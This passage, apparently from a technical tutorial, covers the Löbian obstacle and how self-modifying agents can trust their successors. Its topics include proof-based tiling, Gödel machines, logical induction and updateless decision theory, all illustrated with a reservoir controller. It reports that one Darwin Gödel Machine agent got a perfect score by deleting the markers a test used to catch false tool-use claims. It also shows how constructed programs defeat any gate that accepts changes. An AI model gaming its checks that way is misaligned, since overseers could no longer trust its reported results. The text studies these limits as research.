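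The restriction still lets the machine compare two plans by their total future reward, giving less weight to later days. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, whatever cut-off day we choose for each plan, A's reward up to its cut-off plus the largest reward still possible afterwards is at least B's reward up to its cut-off. This statement has the required form if the rewards, the weights and the total of the weights are computable fractions.

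### Parametric polymorphism

The draft's other repair, which it calls *parametric polymorphism*, lets the machine and its successor use the same theory. It adds to T a symbol κ for some whole number, without any axiom that fixes its value. The new theory, Tκ, has this axiom for every φ:

*If κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.*

If κ does not appear in φ, the axiom gives the soundness statement for φ on the assumption that κ > 0. Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0, so it does not obtain the unconditional soundness statement to which Löb's theorem applies.

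If T is sound, κ could be any whole number. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is some number n. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ.

To use this theory, the reservoir machine must include κ in its goal, which becomes "the valley stays dry for κ seasons". The successor takes over next season and acts only if Tκ proves that its action will keep the valley dry for κ seasons from then. If κ is 0, the machine's goal requires nothing. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom guarantees κ − 1 dry seasons after the handover. The machine itself checks that the present season will be dry, which makes κ seasons in total, so it can install the successor. The successor can approve the next machine in the same way.

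A designer who trusts T knows that this works for every value of κ, and can therefore expect the valley to stay dry for any number of seasons. But the machine's own proofs cover only κ seasons, a number it does not know, as if it would stop trusting its successors after that. Nothing about the reservoir corresponds to κ, so it is hard to say what a belief about κ means. The theory shows that a machine can approve successors as strong as itself, but it is not a plausible set of beliefs for a real controller.

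### The procrastination paradox

Trusting a successor too much causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button at some time. The agent can press it now or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons:

1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found a proof that it will get pressed anyway.
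3. In both cases, the button will get pressed.
4. So I do not need to press it now.

The agent does nothing, repeats the same reasoning at every later step, and never presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. Line 3 depends on trusting a proof the agent has not yet found. That proof depends on another one a step later, and no proof in the sequence depends on the button being pressed.

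An agent that proves its own soundness schema can carry out this argument formally, but such an agent is inconsistent anyway. The informal argument is more worrying because it requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, which need not consist of formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system proposed by Paul Christiano and others, which replaces proofs with probabilities, has almost the same problem. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not stop probabilistic reasoners from trusting themselves, but Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* that Armstrong did not show that they can approve successors.

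An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button. It cannot prove that its future self will press it, so it finds no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ordinary set theory solves the procrastination paradox. Any way of removing the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### The chocolate problem

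A puzzle from the 2017 forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* makes it easier to compare rules for accepting successors. Someone asks a program X one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a *loser*. X can find out whether Peano arithmetic proves any given sentence.

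A program wins if it says yes to chocolate and either rejects every successor or accepts only exact copies of itself. Another winning program accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y wins, but it rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

FairBot's success suggests using Löb's theorem to advantage. Suppose X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, because the sentence is trivial when Y is X. But X also accepts every other program:

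1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". Then X accepts Y.
2. Winners accept only winners. So if X is a winner, Y is a winner.
3. Lines 1 and 2 give the soundness statement for "if X is a winner, Y is a winner".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that sentence, and X accepts Y.

Y could be a program that refuses chocolate, so X is a loser.

The post's solution counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y. X accepts chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If X cannot lose within n steps and Peano arithmetic is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose within n steps either, so X cannot lose within n + 1 steps. By induction,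 X is a winner.

This rule also lets X accept itself and every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner. The earlier argument for accepting losers no longer works. If X accepts Y and cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n − 1 steps, but line 2 would need n. Parametric polymorphism similarly loses one season at each handover. A reader of the post suggested a different rule, under which X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. The two rules are not equivalent, because the step-counting rule accepts at least one program that this one rejects.

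*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes what the program has to prove. It begins with a program called Bot, which accepts a program Y if T proves that Y is "good". A program is good if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting with it says yes to chocolate. For Bot to accept itself, T would have to prove that □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, this amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, which a consistent T cannot prove.

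Payor then replaces "good" with a new property, good′. X is good′ if it says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, □good′(Y). The definition refers to itself only inside a box, so by the fixed-point theorem it has a solution, which is unique up to provable equivalence. The revised Bot accepts Y if □good′(Y). To accept itself, it has to prove that if □good′(Y), then □good′(Y), which is trivial. It also accepts every successor that the original Bot accepted. Payor credits a version of the idea from 13 years earlier to a forum user called Giles.

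The revised Bot proves that a proof of safety will exist whenever it accepts a successor, but not that the successor is safe. To conclude that every successor says yes to chocolate, we have to assume that T is sound. A designer may make this assumption, but the Bot cannot prove it. The repair is also narrow. In Payor's example, the revised Bot rejects a program that accepts any Y for which T proves that a proof of good′(Y) exists. To accept this program, the Bot would need □□p → □p, the principle in the fifth row of our table of laws, which GL does not prove.

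The method also depends on the goal. Keeping the valley dry and always saying yes to chocolate are goals that a program must meet at every step. Suppose instead that the goal is to press a button at some time. The corresponding definition would count X as good′ if it presses the button now or hands over to a successor that T proves is good′. Now let X be a program that never presses the button and always hands over to an exact copy of itself. Then good′(X) is equivalent to □good′(X), so it is a Henkin sentence and T proves it. X passes the test without ever pressing the button, which is the procrastination paradox again.

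### Gödel machines

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a complete design for a program that rewrites itself. One part of the program works on its ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs. The program can change any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves that the change will lead to a higher expected payoff than keeping its present code and continuing to search.

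Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies to this design because a Gödel machine cannot prove the soundness of another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. Their method therefore lets the machine approve only rewrites that use weaker theories. They also find that the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than making no change. If it makes no change, it will still be a Gödel machine with the same theory, and as far as it can prove, that theory might be inconsistent. A machine with an inconsistent theory can find a "proof" for any plan, so the machine cannot rule out that its unchanged self would choose the best plan by luck.

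*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a limit that remains even if we ignore self-trust. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Program q improves on p if q scores 1 and p scores 0. Program p may score 0 because it runs forever, and no method can confirm this in every case. A computer can list all the improvements that a given theory proves, but no computer can list all the true improvements and nothing else. If the theory missed only finitely many, we could add them to complete the list, so it must miss infinitely many.

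A machine of this type never accepts a bad change if its theory is sound, but it rejects many good ones.

### Replacing proofs with tests

According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical successors to the Gödel machine have replaced proof with statistical estimates. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and the code it uses to edit files and run commands. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, lets it change its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds that version to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model does not change. Versions with low scores can stay in the archive because a better version may descend from them.

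Its developers reported that the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These gains are substantial for a system that proves nothing about its rewrites, but they do not show that it could keep improving without outside help. Zhang and colleagues point out that it still depends on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

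The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at ICLR in 2026, changes how the system chooses which agent to develop further. A high-scoring agent may produce worse descendants than a weaker one, so the system estimates *clade-metaproductivity*, a measure of how well an agent's descendants perform (a clade is an agent and all its descendants). Its developers reported better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine on both benchmarks, with less computation. This measure is closer to the aim of the original Gödel machine, which also judges a rewrite by its long-term effects, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates those effects from the same type of test.

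Tests cannot detect a change that improves the score without improving the agent. One experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

### What a test can guarantee

Moser and colleagues ask whether a better test could solve this problem. They call the program that accepts or rejects a change a *gate*, and require it always to reach a decision. They prove that, for the score defined above, no gate accepts every improvement and nothing else. Let p be a program that scores 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, which we met in Alexander's construction, guarantees that such a q exists. The gate therefore accepts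 q exactly when q is not an improvement.

Asking the search only to find *some* improvement in a list of proposals does not help. Moser and colleagues construct a list in which one program is like q and the rest are copies of p. The program like q scores 0 if the search chooses it and 1 if not, so the search either picks a bad proposal or misses the only good one.

Making the gate random does not help either. If a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every proposal, an ordinary program can simulate all the possible tosses and take the more likely decision. That program would be the gate that the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem is about computable procedures, so it does not cover a gate that consults a person.

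Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can decide in general whether another program behaves in a given way. They also construct a program that defeats the gate, and they extend the result to searching a list. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that a gate will fail on the proposals it actually receives.

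We can avoid the impossibility by setting limits. Suppose the gate examines at most B proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and counts only answers that a program gives within t steps. It can then run every proposal and choose one that improves this limited score, if there is one. The program q would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than t steps, so its limited score is 0 and it no longer causes a problem.

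The limited score can still move in the wrong direction. Moser and colleagues give a series of programs in which every change raises the limited score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
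| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version solves one more task within the time limit but loses the ability to solve another. The gate doesn't detect the loss because the earlier version solved that task too slowly to get credit. This can happen without self-reference or any attempt to cheat. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow solutions. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

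With more time, the reservoir machine's designer could test each rewrite on the 98 recorded seasons, but the water never passed mark 9 in any of them. A rewrite could handle all 98 correctly and still open the wrong gate the first time the water rises higher. A proof could cover that case, provided that T's axioms about water are true above mark 9.

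## Trusting its own later judgement by probability

The reservoir machine usually cannot prove or test today whether next season's conclusions will be right, but it can still be more or less confident in them. Suppose it gives each sentence a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The question is then how far its credence today should depend on its later credence. Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle to this kind of self-trust. A suitable machine can learn to trust its later credences more than its present ones without contradicting itself.

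### Credences about credences

Write P(φ) for the machine's credence in φ, and suppose that its language can also express statements about P. We might require the machine to know its own credences exactly, so that whenever P(φ) has some value, the machine is certain that it has this value. The diagonal lemma makes this impossible. It supplies a sentence L, a probabilistic version of the liar, that is equivalent to "P(L) is below 1":

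- If P(L) is below 1, the machine is certain of this, and therefore certain of L. So P(L) is 1.
- If P(L) is 1, the machine is certain of this, and therefore certain that L is false. So P(L) is 0.

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz ask for slightly less. Under their *reflection principle*, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

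if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The machine can be certain of its credence to within any margin of error, however small, without being certain of the exact value. The first case above still leads to a contradiction, because we can take b = 1, but the second no longer does. If P(L) is 1, then b has to be larger than 1, so the machine is certain only that P(L) lies between 0.999 and 1.001, between 0.999999 and 1.000001, and so on. It can consistently be certain of L as well, which means it believes that P(L) is below 1 by less than any positive fraction it can name. The drawback is that the machine is certain of something false, since P(L) is exactly 1.

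The four found this result at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a theory cannot define truth for its own language.

They use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such credences exist. Each candidate P determines a collection, made up of all the coherent credence assignments that give probability 1 to whatever the reflection principle requires when applied to P. The theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own collection, and this P satisfies the principle.

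The proof gives no way to calculate P, and no program can calculate it. If a program could approximate these credences as closely as we liked, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and accept each sentence or its negation, always choosing one whose conjunction with our earlier choices has positive credence. This would give a computable, consistent theory that decides every sentence, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

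### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes credences that a program can compute and improve day by day. It treats the credence in a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Pₙ(lowering is safe) is the machine's credence on day n that lowering the water is safe. If this credence is 0.6, anyone may buy or sell a share in that sentence for 60 cents.

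Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of T with a proof of at most n characters. *Traders* are programs that read the prices up to the current day and place orders. Each trader's computing time on day n may grow no faster than some power of n.

Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the list so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader of this type exploits the market, and such a sequence is called a *logical inductor*.

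Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then and makes 50 cents on every later share, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that T never decides. Suppose T proves "φ or χ" but neither φ nor χ, and shares of φ and χ are priced at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 together once "φ or χ" is on the list. A trader that can keep making this purchase exploits the market, so the criterion also constrains the prices of undecided sentences.

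The criterion weakens an older argument about rational belief, which says that a person's credences should not allow a bookmaker to offer a set of bets, called a *Dutch book*, that the person is sure to lose. A bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the person does not can always arrange such bets, so avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing all the logical consequences of one's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient program can win without limit.

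### How the algorithm sets its prices

A trader's orders must be a continuous function of the prices, so that a very small change in price makes only a small change in what it buys. This makes it possible to find prices at which a given trader cannot profit. Suppose the price of each sentence rises if the trader wants to buy it and falls if the trader wants to sell it. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader leaves each sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can earn the trader a profit.

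In a talk also titled *Logical Induction*, Critch points out that the same theorem can be used to satisfy many other conditions of this type. A computer only needs to approximate the fixed point. It can choose prices at which the trader gains at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on, for a total of at most $1.

The algorithm handles all traders at once by combining them into a single large trader, which takes more of them into account each day. It limits how much each trader can lose and gives later traders smaller weights, so their combined losses stay bounded. If any trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too. But the large trader never gains more than $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

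### What an inductor learns about proofs

A logical inductor can learn to predict theorems long before it can prove them. Suppose the reservoir machine has a simulation of season n that takes far longer to run as n grows, and that "the simulation of season n ends with a dry valley" is provable for every n. The sentences are easy to write down, so the machine's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if it won't find the proof for centuries. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 10 cents.

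The machine also gains some confidence that T is consistent. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the machine's credence on day n that T has no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem because it concerns only proofs of bounded length, and the credence never has to reach 1. T does not settle the general statement ¬□⊥, and the machine's credence in it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

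As we saw earlier, a consistent machine can never prove that its search for a proof will fail. But a logical inductor can become almost certain that such a search will not succeed within f(n) steps, for any computable f. This gives the designer a better reason to stop a hopeless search than an arbitrary deadline.

### A sentence about its own price

Since T can describe the algorithm, the diagonal lemma gives us, for each day n, a sentence Dₙ that is equivalent to "the price of Dₙ on day n is below one half". No price seems right:

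- At 40 cents, Dₙ is true. A share pays $1, so a buyer makes 60 cents.
- At 60 cents, Dₙ is false. A share pays nothing, so a seller makes 60 cents.
- At exactly 50 cents, Dₙ is also false, and a seller makes 50 cents.

A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. But its orders would jump at 50 cents, which the continuity rule forbids. If a permitted trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, it must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that traders can see the prices but do not react to differences below a certain size.

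Over time, the algorithm takes account of traders that react to smaller and smaller differences, and their trades make the price of Dₙ on day n converge to one half. Whether a particular Dₙ is true depends on digits of the price that are too fine for the traders to use, so they can predict it no better than a coin toss. The machine can later compute the old price, and its credence in that Dₙ then moves towards 0 or 1.

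Logical inductors therefore satisfy an approximate reflection principle. It applies to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down quickly, and to any interval from a to b. If the credence in φₙ on day n lies inside the interval by a small margin, the machine becomes almost certain on day n that this credence lies in the interval. The margin can shrink to zero as n grows. In the 2013 system the imprecision is smaller than any positive fraction, whereas in a logical inductor it is an ordinary positive number on each day, which is why a program can compute the credences.

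### The self-trust theorem

Suppose today is day n, and let m be a later day that a program can calculate from n reasonably quickly, such as day 2n. Let φₙ be a sentence about a decision, such as "lowering the water in season n is safe". Choose a threshold p and a small margin δ. Then define a weight w that depends on the machine's credence in φₙ on day m:

- w is 0 if that credence is p or lower.
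- w is 1 if it is p + δ or higher.
- In between, w rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

So w is a blurred version of "my later credence will be above p". Let Eₙ be the average value that the machine expects on day n, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w).

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right side, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The formula means that the machine's present credence in φₙ, given that its later credence in φₙ will be above p, is at least about p.

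For example, let p be 0.9 and δ be 0.01. A later credence of 0.90 gives w = 0, one of 0.905 gives w = 0.5, and one of 0.91 or more gives w = 1. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 40% chance that w will be 1 and a 60% chance that it will be 0. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. On a late enough day, the machine must therefore give a credence of at least about 0.36 to "I will be confident that lowering is safe, and it is safe", which is 90% of the probability it gives to being confident.

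If the machine broke this rule repeatedly, a trader could make money from it. Today the trader buys a contract that pays w dollars if φₙ is true, and funds it by selling a contract that pays p × w dollars whether or not φₙ is true. If the left side of the formula is lower than the right, the trader has money left over. On day m the trader knows w, and the first contract amounts to w shares in φₙ. If w is 0, the trader owes nothing. If w is above 0, the price of φₙ is above p, so the trader can sell the shares for more than it owes. Either way, it keeps the money left over and can repeat the trade.

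A related result is that the machine cannot foresee which way it will change its mind. In the long run, its credence today matches the expected value of its credence on day m. If it thinks its later credence is equally likely to be 0.92 or 0.30, its present credence should be about 0.61.

### Comparing the theorem with soundness

The theorem looks like the soundness statement □φ → φ, but it differs from it in several ways:

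| | Soundness statement | Self-trust theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Later judgement | The machine proves φ | The machine's credence in φₙ is above p |
| When | At any time | On a particular later day m |
| What follows | φ is true | Credence in φₙ should be at least about p |
| Precision | Exact | Blurred by δ, with an error that shrinks over time |
| What it covers | One sentence φ | A sequence of sentences that is easy to write down |
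| Its status | A sentence that T would have to prove | A fact about the machine's credences, which we prove from outside |
| Consequence | T proves φ, by Löb's theorem | Credence in φₙ today can be low |

The last row matters most to the designer. Unlike a proof of the soundness statement, the self-trust theorem does not commit the machine to concluding that lowering is safe. If the machine thinks there is a 10% chance that it will become 90% confident that lowering is safe, the theorem only requires it to be at least about 9% confident today.

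T is still subject to Löb's theorem, so if T leaves φ undecided, the machine's credence in □φ → φ stays below 1 even in the limit. The machine has good reason to rely on its later judgement, but it isn't certain that its proofs are right.

The margin δ is needed because of sentences such as S, which is equivalent to "my credence in S on day m is at most 0.9". If that later credence is above 0.9, S is false, so the machine's credence in S, conditional on its later credence being above 0.9, should be 0 and not 0.9. But by the reasoning we used for Dₙ, the later credence settles extremely close to 0.9. Even if it is slightly above 0.9, w is nearly 0, so both sides of the formula are nearly 0 and the theorem holds.

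### Where the guarantee stops

These results all concern the long run. We could set every credence to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. The designer therefore does not know whether day 99 is late enough to trust the machine.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has no way to prioritise relevant questions, so it could work on prime numbers during a flood. A real controller needs a good answer to one question before a deadline, but the theorems guarantee good answers only to long sequences of questions, after an unspecified delay.

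Even a perfect version of this probabilistic trust would not establish whether the later machine will act well. That machine could use accurate credences to pursue any goal, including keeping the turbines running by flooding the valley. It may also use them badly, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem did with its accurate knowledge of the payoffs. To trust a successor's decisions, the machine also needs some assurance about the successor's goal and how it chooses.

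### Successors that maximise expected payoff

By 2024, Abram Demski had lost interest in approaches to successors based on Löb's theorem. He thought results using probability could be strong enough, with less contrived solutions. He also preferred proving that the whole system is safe, rather than requiring a proof for each action. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to help explain cooperation.

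Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport followed this approach in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Whether an agent trusts its own later self in this sense depends on how it makes decisions.

Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. An agent that takes the result into account will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would want to change how its later self decides.

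*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. An updateless agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, if payoffs depend only on how it behaves. This is because, for any plan that includes self-modification, a plan without it produces the same behaviour and is therefore just as good. But this agent works out every response in advance, so it never has to trust a decision that it has not yet made.

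Dai's original version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent presses either a red or a green button on each of two occasions, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now and get $5 instead of $10.

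The most informative result in *Understanding Trust* is about this version. In terms of the reservoir, suppose that in spring the machine could rewire itself so that it will open a side gate if the water rises in autumn. The argument against rewiring is:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as making no change in spring and opening the side gate in autumn anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a spring action without rewiring and an autumn action.
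3. The machine expects to get at least the value of this best combination if its later self takes the autumn action that belongs to it, whatever that action turns out to be.
4. The later self's usual rule will select that autumn action.
5. The machine knows that its later self will follow its usual rule.
6. So rewiring is worth no more than the best spring action without rewiring.

Line 1 is the assumption that the world does not reward or punish the act of rewiring, and lines 3, 4 and 5 are also assumptions. A modification must change only one response and must not lead to further modifications. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe their results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge that the restrictions are severe.

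Line 3, which the paper calls *faith in joint argmax*, is the weakest. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Line 3 has the same role as the soundness statement in the argument that the Löbian obstacle blocked. Löb's theorem does not rule it out, but the paper assumes it without showing how a machine with limited computing power could come to satisfy it.

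Logical induction, an obvious way to fill the gap, does not fit well with an updateless agent. Such an agent relies on its earliest credences, and a logical inductor's earliest credences may be almost anything. On any day, a logical inductor also has credences in only a limited set of sentences, and a sentence listing all those credences is longer than any sentence in that set. The agent therefore has no credence in a full description of its own state of mind, and without one it cannot plan for that state. *Understanding Trust* outlines Sam Eisenstat's modified inductor, which deals with the second problem, but leaves a full theorem for later work.

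### Learning not to modify oneself

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated research note with no sign of outside review, tries to replace the assumption of joint argmax with learning. It first lets line 3 be wrong by a small amount ε. The error carries over to line 6 without growing, so the machine never prefers a modification by more than ε.

The note then considers an agent that faces the same type of decision in many rounds and learns from the payoffs. It uses a design that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. In this design, hypotheses recommend actions and promise specific payoffs, and the agent checks whether the promises hold. According to the note, the average error over all rounds tends to zero. With some further assumptions, so does the average strength of the agent's preference for modifying itself.

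An agent's average error can tend to zero even though it never stops making large errors. If it made an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round, and the average would keep falling. This is a serious weakness for the reservoir machine, because the water may first pass mark 9 in a round when the agent makes a large error.

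The further assumptions come in three versions. In the first, the agent's action after one observation gives no information about its action after another, and one action is best whatever the agent does after the other observation. The second drops this independence and requires only that the agent's chosen action is best for each possible action after the other observation. The agent may then settle on a stable policy that is not the best available.

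In the third version, the agent tries every combination of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. This removes the assumptions about which action is best, but the designer has to let the machine open the emergency gate repeatedly, in all conditions. That is acceptable in a simulation, but on a real reservoir the first trial could flood the valley. The note also assumes that each combination's average payoff stays the same, so it does not cover a reservoir whose behaviour changes.

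In all three versions, the agent and its modified successor use the same set of credences. The note leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, as a newly built machine would. In the mentor profile *Abram Demski*, Demski describes a similar question as his current focus. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

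The self-trust theorem does not answer this question. In our argument for it, the trader bought a contract today and sold its shares later in the same market, where the price of φₙ was then sure to be above p. If the high price is in another machine's market, the trader may be unable to sell at that price in its own.

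## Events the machine can describe but has never observed

The later judgements that matter most to the reservoir machine are those it will make after something new has happened. Let E be "the water passes mark 9 in season 99", the sentence we used earlier to illustrate an unseen event. There are three possibilities:

- T proves E. For example, the engineers may plan to fill the reservoir to mark 10 in season 99, and T's axioms about inflow and gates may imply that the plan will work.
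- T refutes E. T may contain an axiom stating that an overflow channel always carries away water above mark 9.
- T leaves E undecided, because its axioms about water allow both outcomes.

The records do not settle which of these holds. They give T 98 axioms, such as "the water did not pass mark 9 in season 1", and none of them mentions season 99. In one possible history, the water stands at mark 5 in seasons 1 to 98 and at mark 10 in season 99. If this history satisfies all of T's axioms, T cannot refute E, because whatever T proves holds in every history that satisfies its axioms. By the same reasoning, T does not prove E if the axioms also hold in a second history, where the water stands at mark 5 in all 99 seasons.

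A thousand dry seasons would not change this argument. The induction axioms of Peano arithmetic don't help either, despite their name. They let the machine conclude that every season is dry only if it can prove that each dry season is followed by another, and the records don't establish this. The designer could add an axiom that links past and future, such as "the water never rises above the highest recorded mark". The machine would then refute E, but only because the designer had assumed that nothing new would happen.

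### What the machine considers impossible

In *joining*, a thread that Argand (2008) opened on the Everything List mailing list, John Mikes remarked that people have met many things that once looked impossible. He wondered whether Marchal's Löbian machine considered anything impossible. Marchal replied in January 2008 and suggested reading "necessary" as "provable" and "possible" as "consistent". The next month, he explained "consistent" as "not ruled out".

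With these definitions, the machine considers E impossible if it proves ¬E. It therefore considers 1 = 2 impossible, but it does not consider an event impossible merely because it has never observed one like it.

Marchal added that the machine cannot prove that anything is possible, even 1 = 1. "E is possible" is the sentence ¬□¬E, and we saw that only an inconsistent machine proves a sentence of the form ¬□p. For 1 = 1, the sentence amounts to ¬□⊥, which means that the machine is consistent.

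If T leaves E undecided, the machine cannot prove that E is undecided. At best, it can prove this by assuming its own consistency. The imagined history in which the water reaches mark 10 is a simple list of numbers, so the machine may be able to verify in T that the history satisfies the water axioms. From this it can prove "if I am consistent, E is possible". The designer should not make the machine wait for an unconditional proof that an event is possible before preparing for it, because the machine will never find one.

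### Planning for an undecided event

If the water passes mark 9, the machine will record this, which adds E to its axioms and makes its theory T + E. By the *deduction theorem*, T + E proves φ exactly when T proves E → φ, so the machine can work out today what it would believe in that case.

If T proves E → φ, then adding E gives φ immediately. For the other direction, take any proof of φ in T + E and write "E →" in front of every line. T can justify each of the new lines:

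- If the old line is an axiom of T, T also proves that E implies it.
- If the old line is E, the new line is E → E, which is a logical truth.
- If the old line B follows from earlier lines A and A → B, the new versions of those lines are E → A and E → (A → B), which together imply E → B.

The last new line is E → φ. (Rules for "every" and "some" need a similar step.)

The machine can therefore prepare for high water by collecting proofs of the form E → φ, such as "if the water passes mark 9, closing gate 2 keeps the valley dry". If it can also prove that closing gate 2 keeps the valley dry when the water does not pass mark 9, it can close the gate without knowing which will happen.

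We saw with the five-and-ten problem that implications can mislead a machine about its own actions. They are safer here because E is about the water, so a proof about the machine's program does not make E false. The difficulty could return if the water level depended on gates the machine controls.

Converting the proofs is mechanical, and T has induction, so T can prove that the conversion always works. Write □ᴱφ for "T + E proves φ". Then T proves □ᴱφ ↔ □(E → φ), which is the *formalised* deduction theorem.

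We can now ask whether the machine can also approve, in advance, conclusions that it has not yet worked out. Suppose that T + E proves the soundness statement □ᴱφ → φ. Then T proves:

1. E → (□ᴱφ → φ), by the deduction theorem
2. E → (□(E → φ) → φ), by the formalised deduction theorem
3. □(E → φ) → (E → φ), by changing the order of the conditions in line 2
4. E → φ, by Löb's theorem from line 3

Let φ be "lowering the water is safe". Line 1 then means "if the water passes mark 9 and I prove that lowering is safe, then lowering is safe". The machine can prove this only if it can already prove "if the water passes mark 9, lowering is safe". It can prove particular conclusions about high water in advance, but it cannot give a general guarantee that the conclusions it reaches later will be correct.

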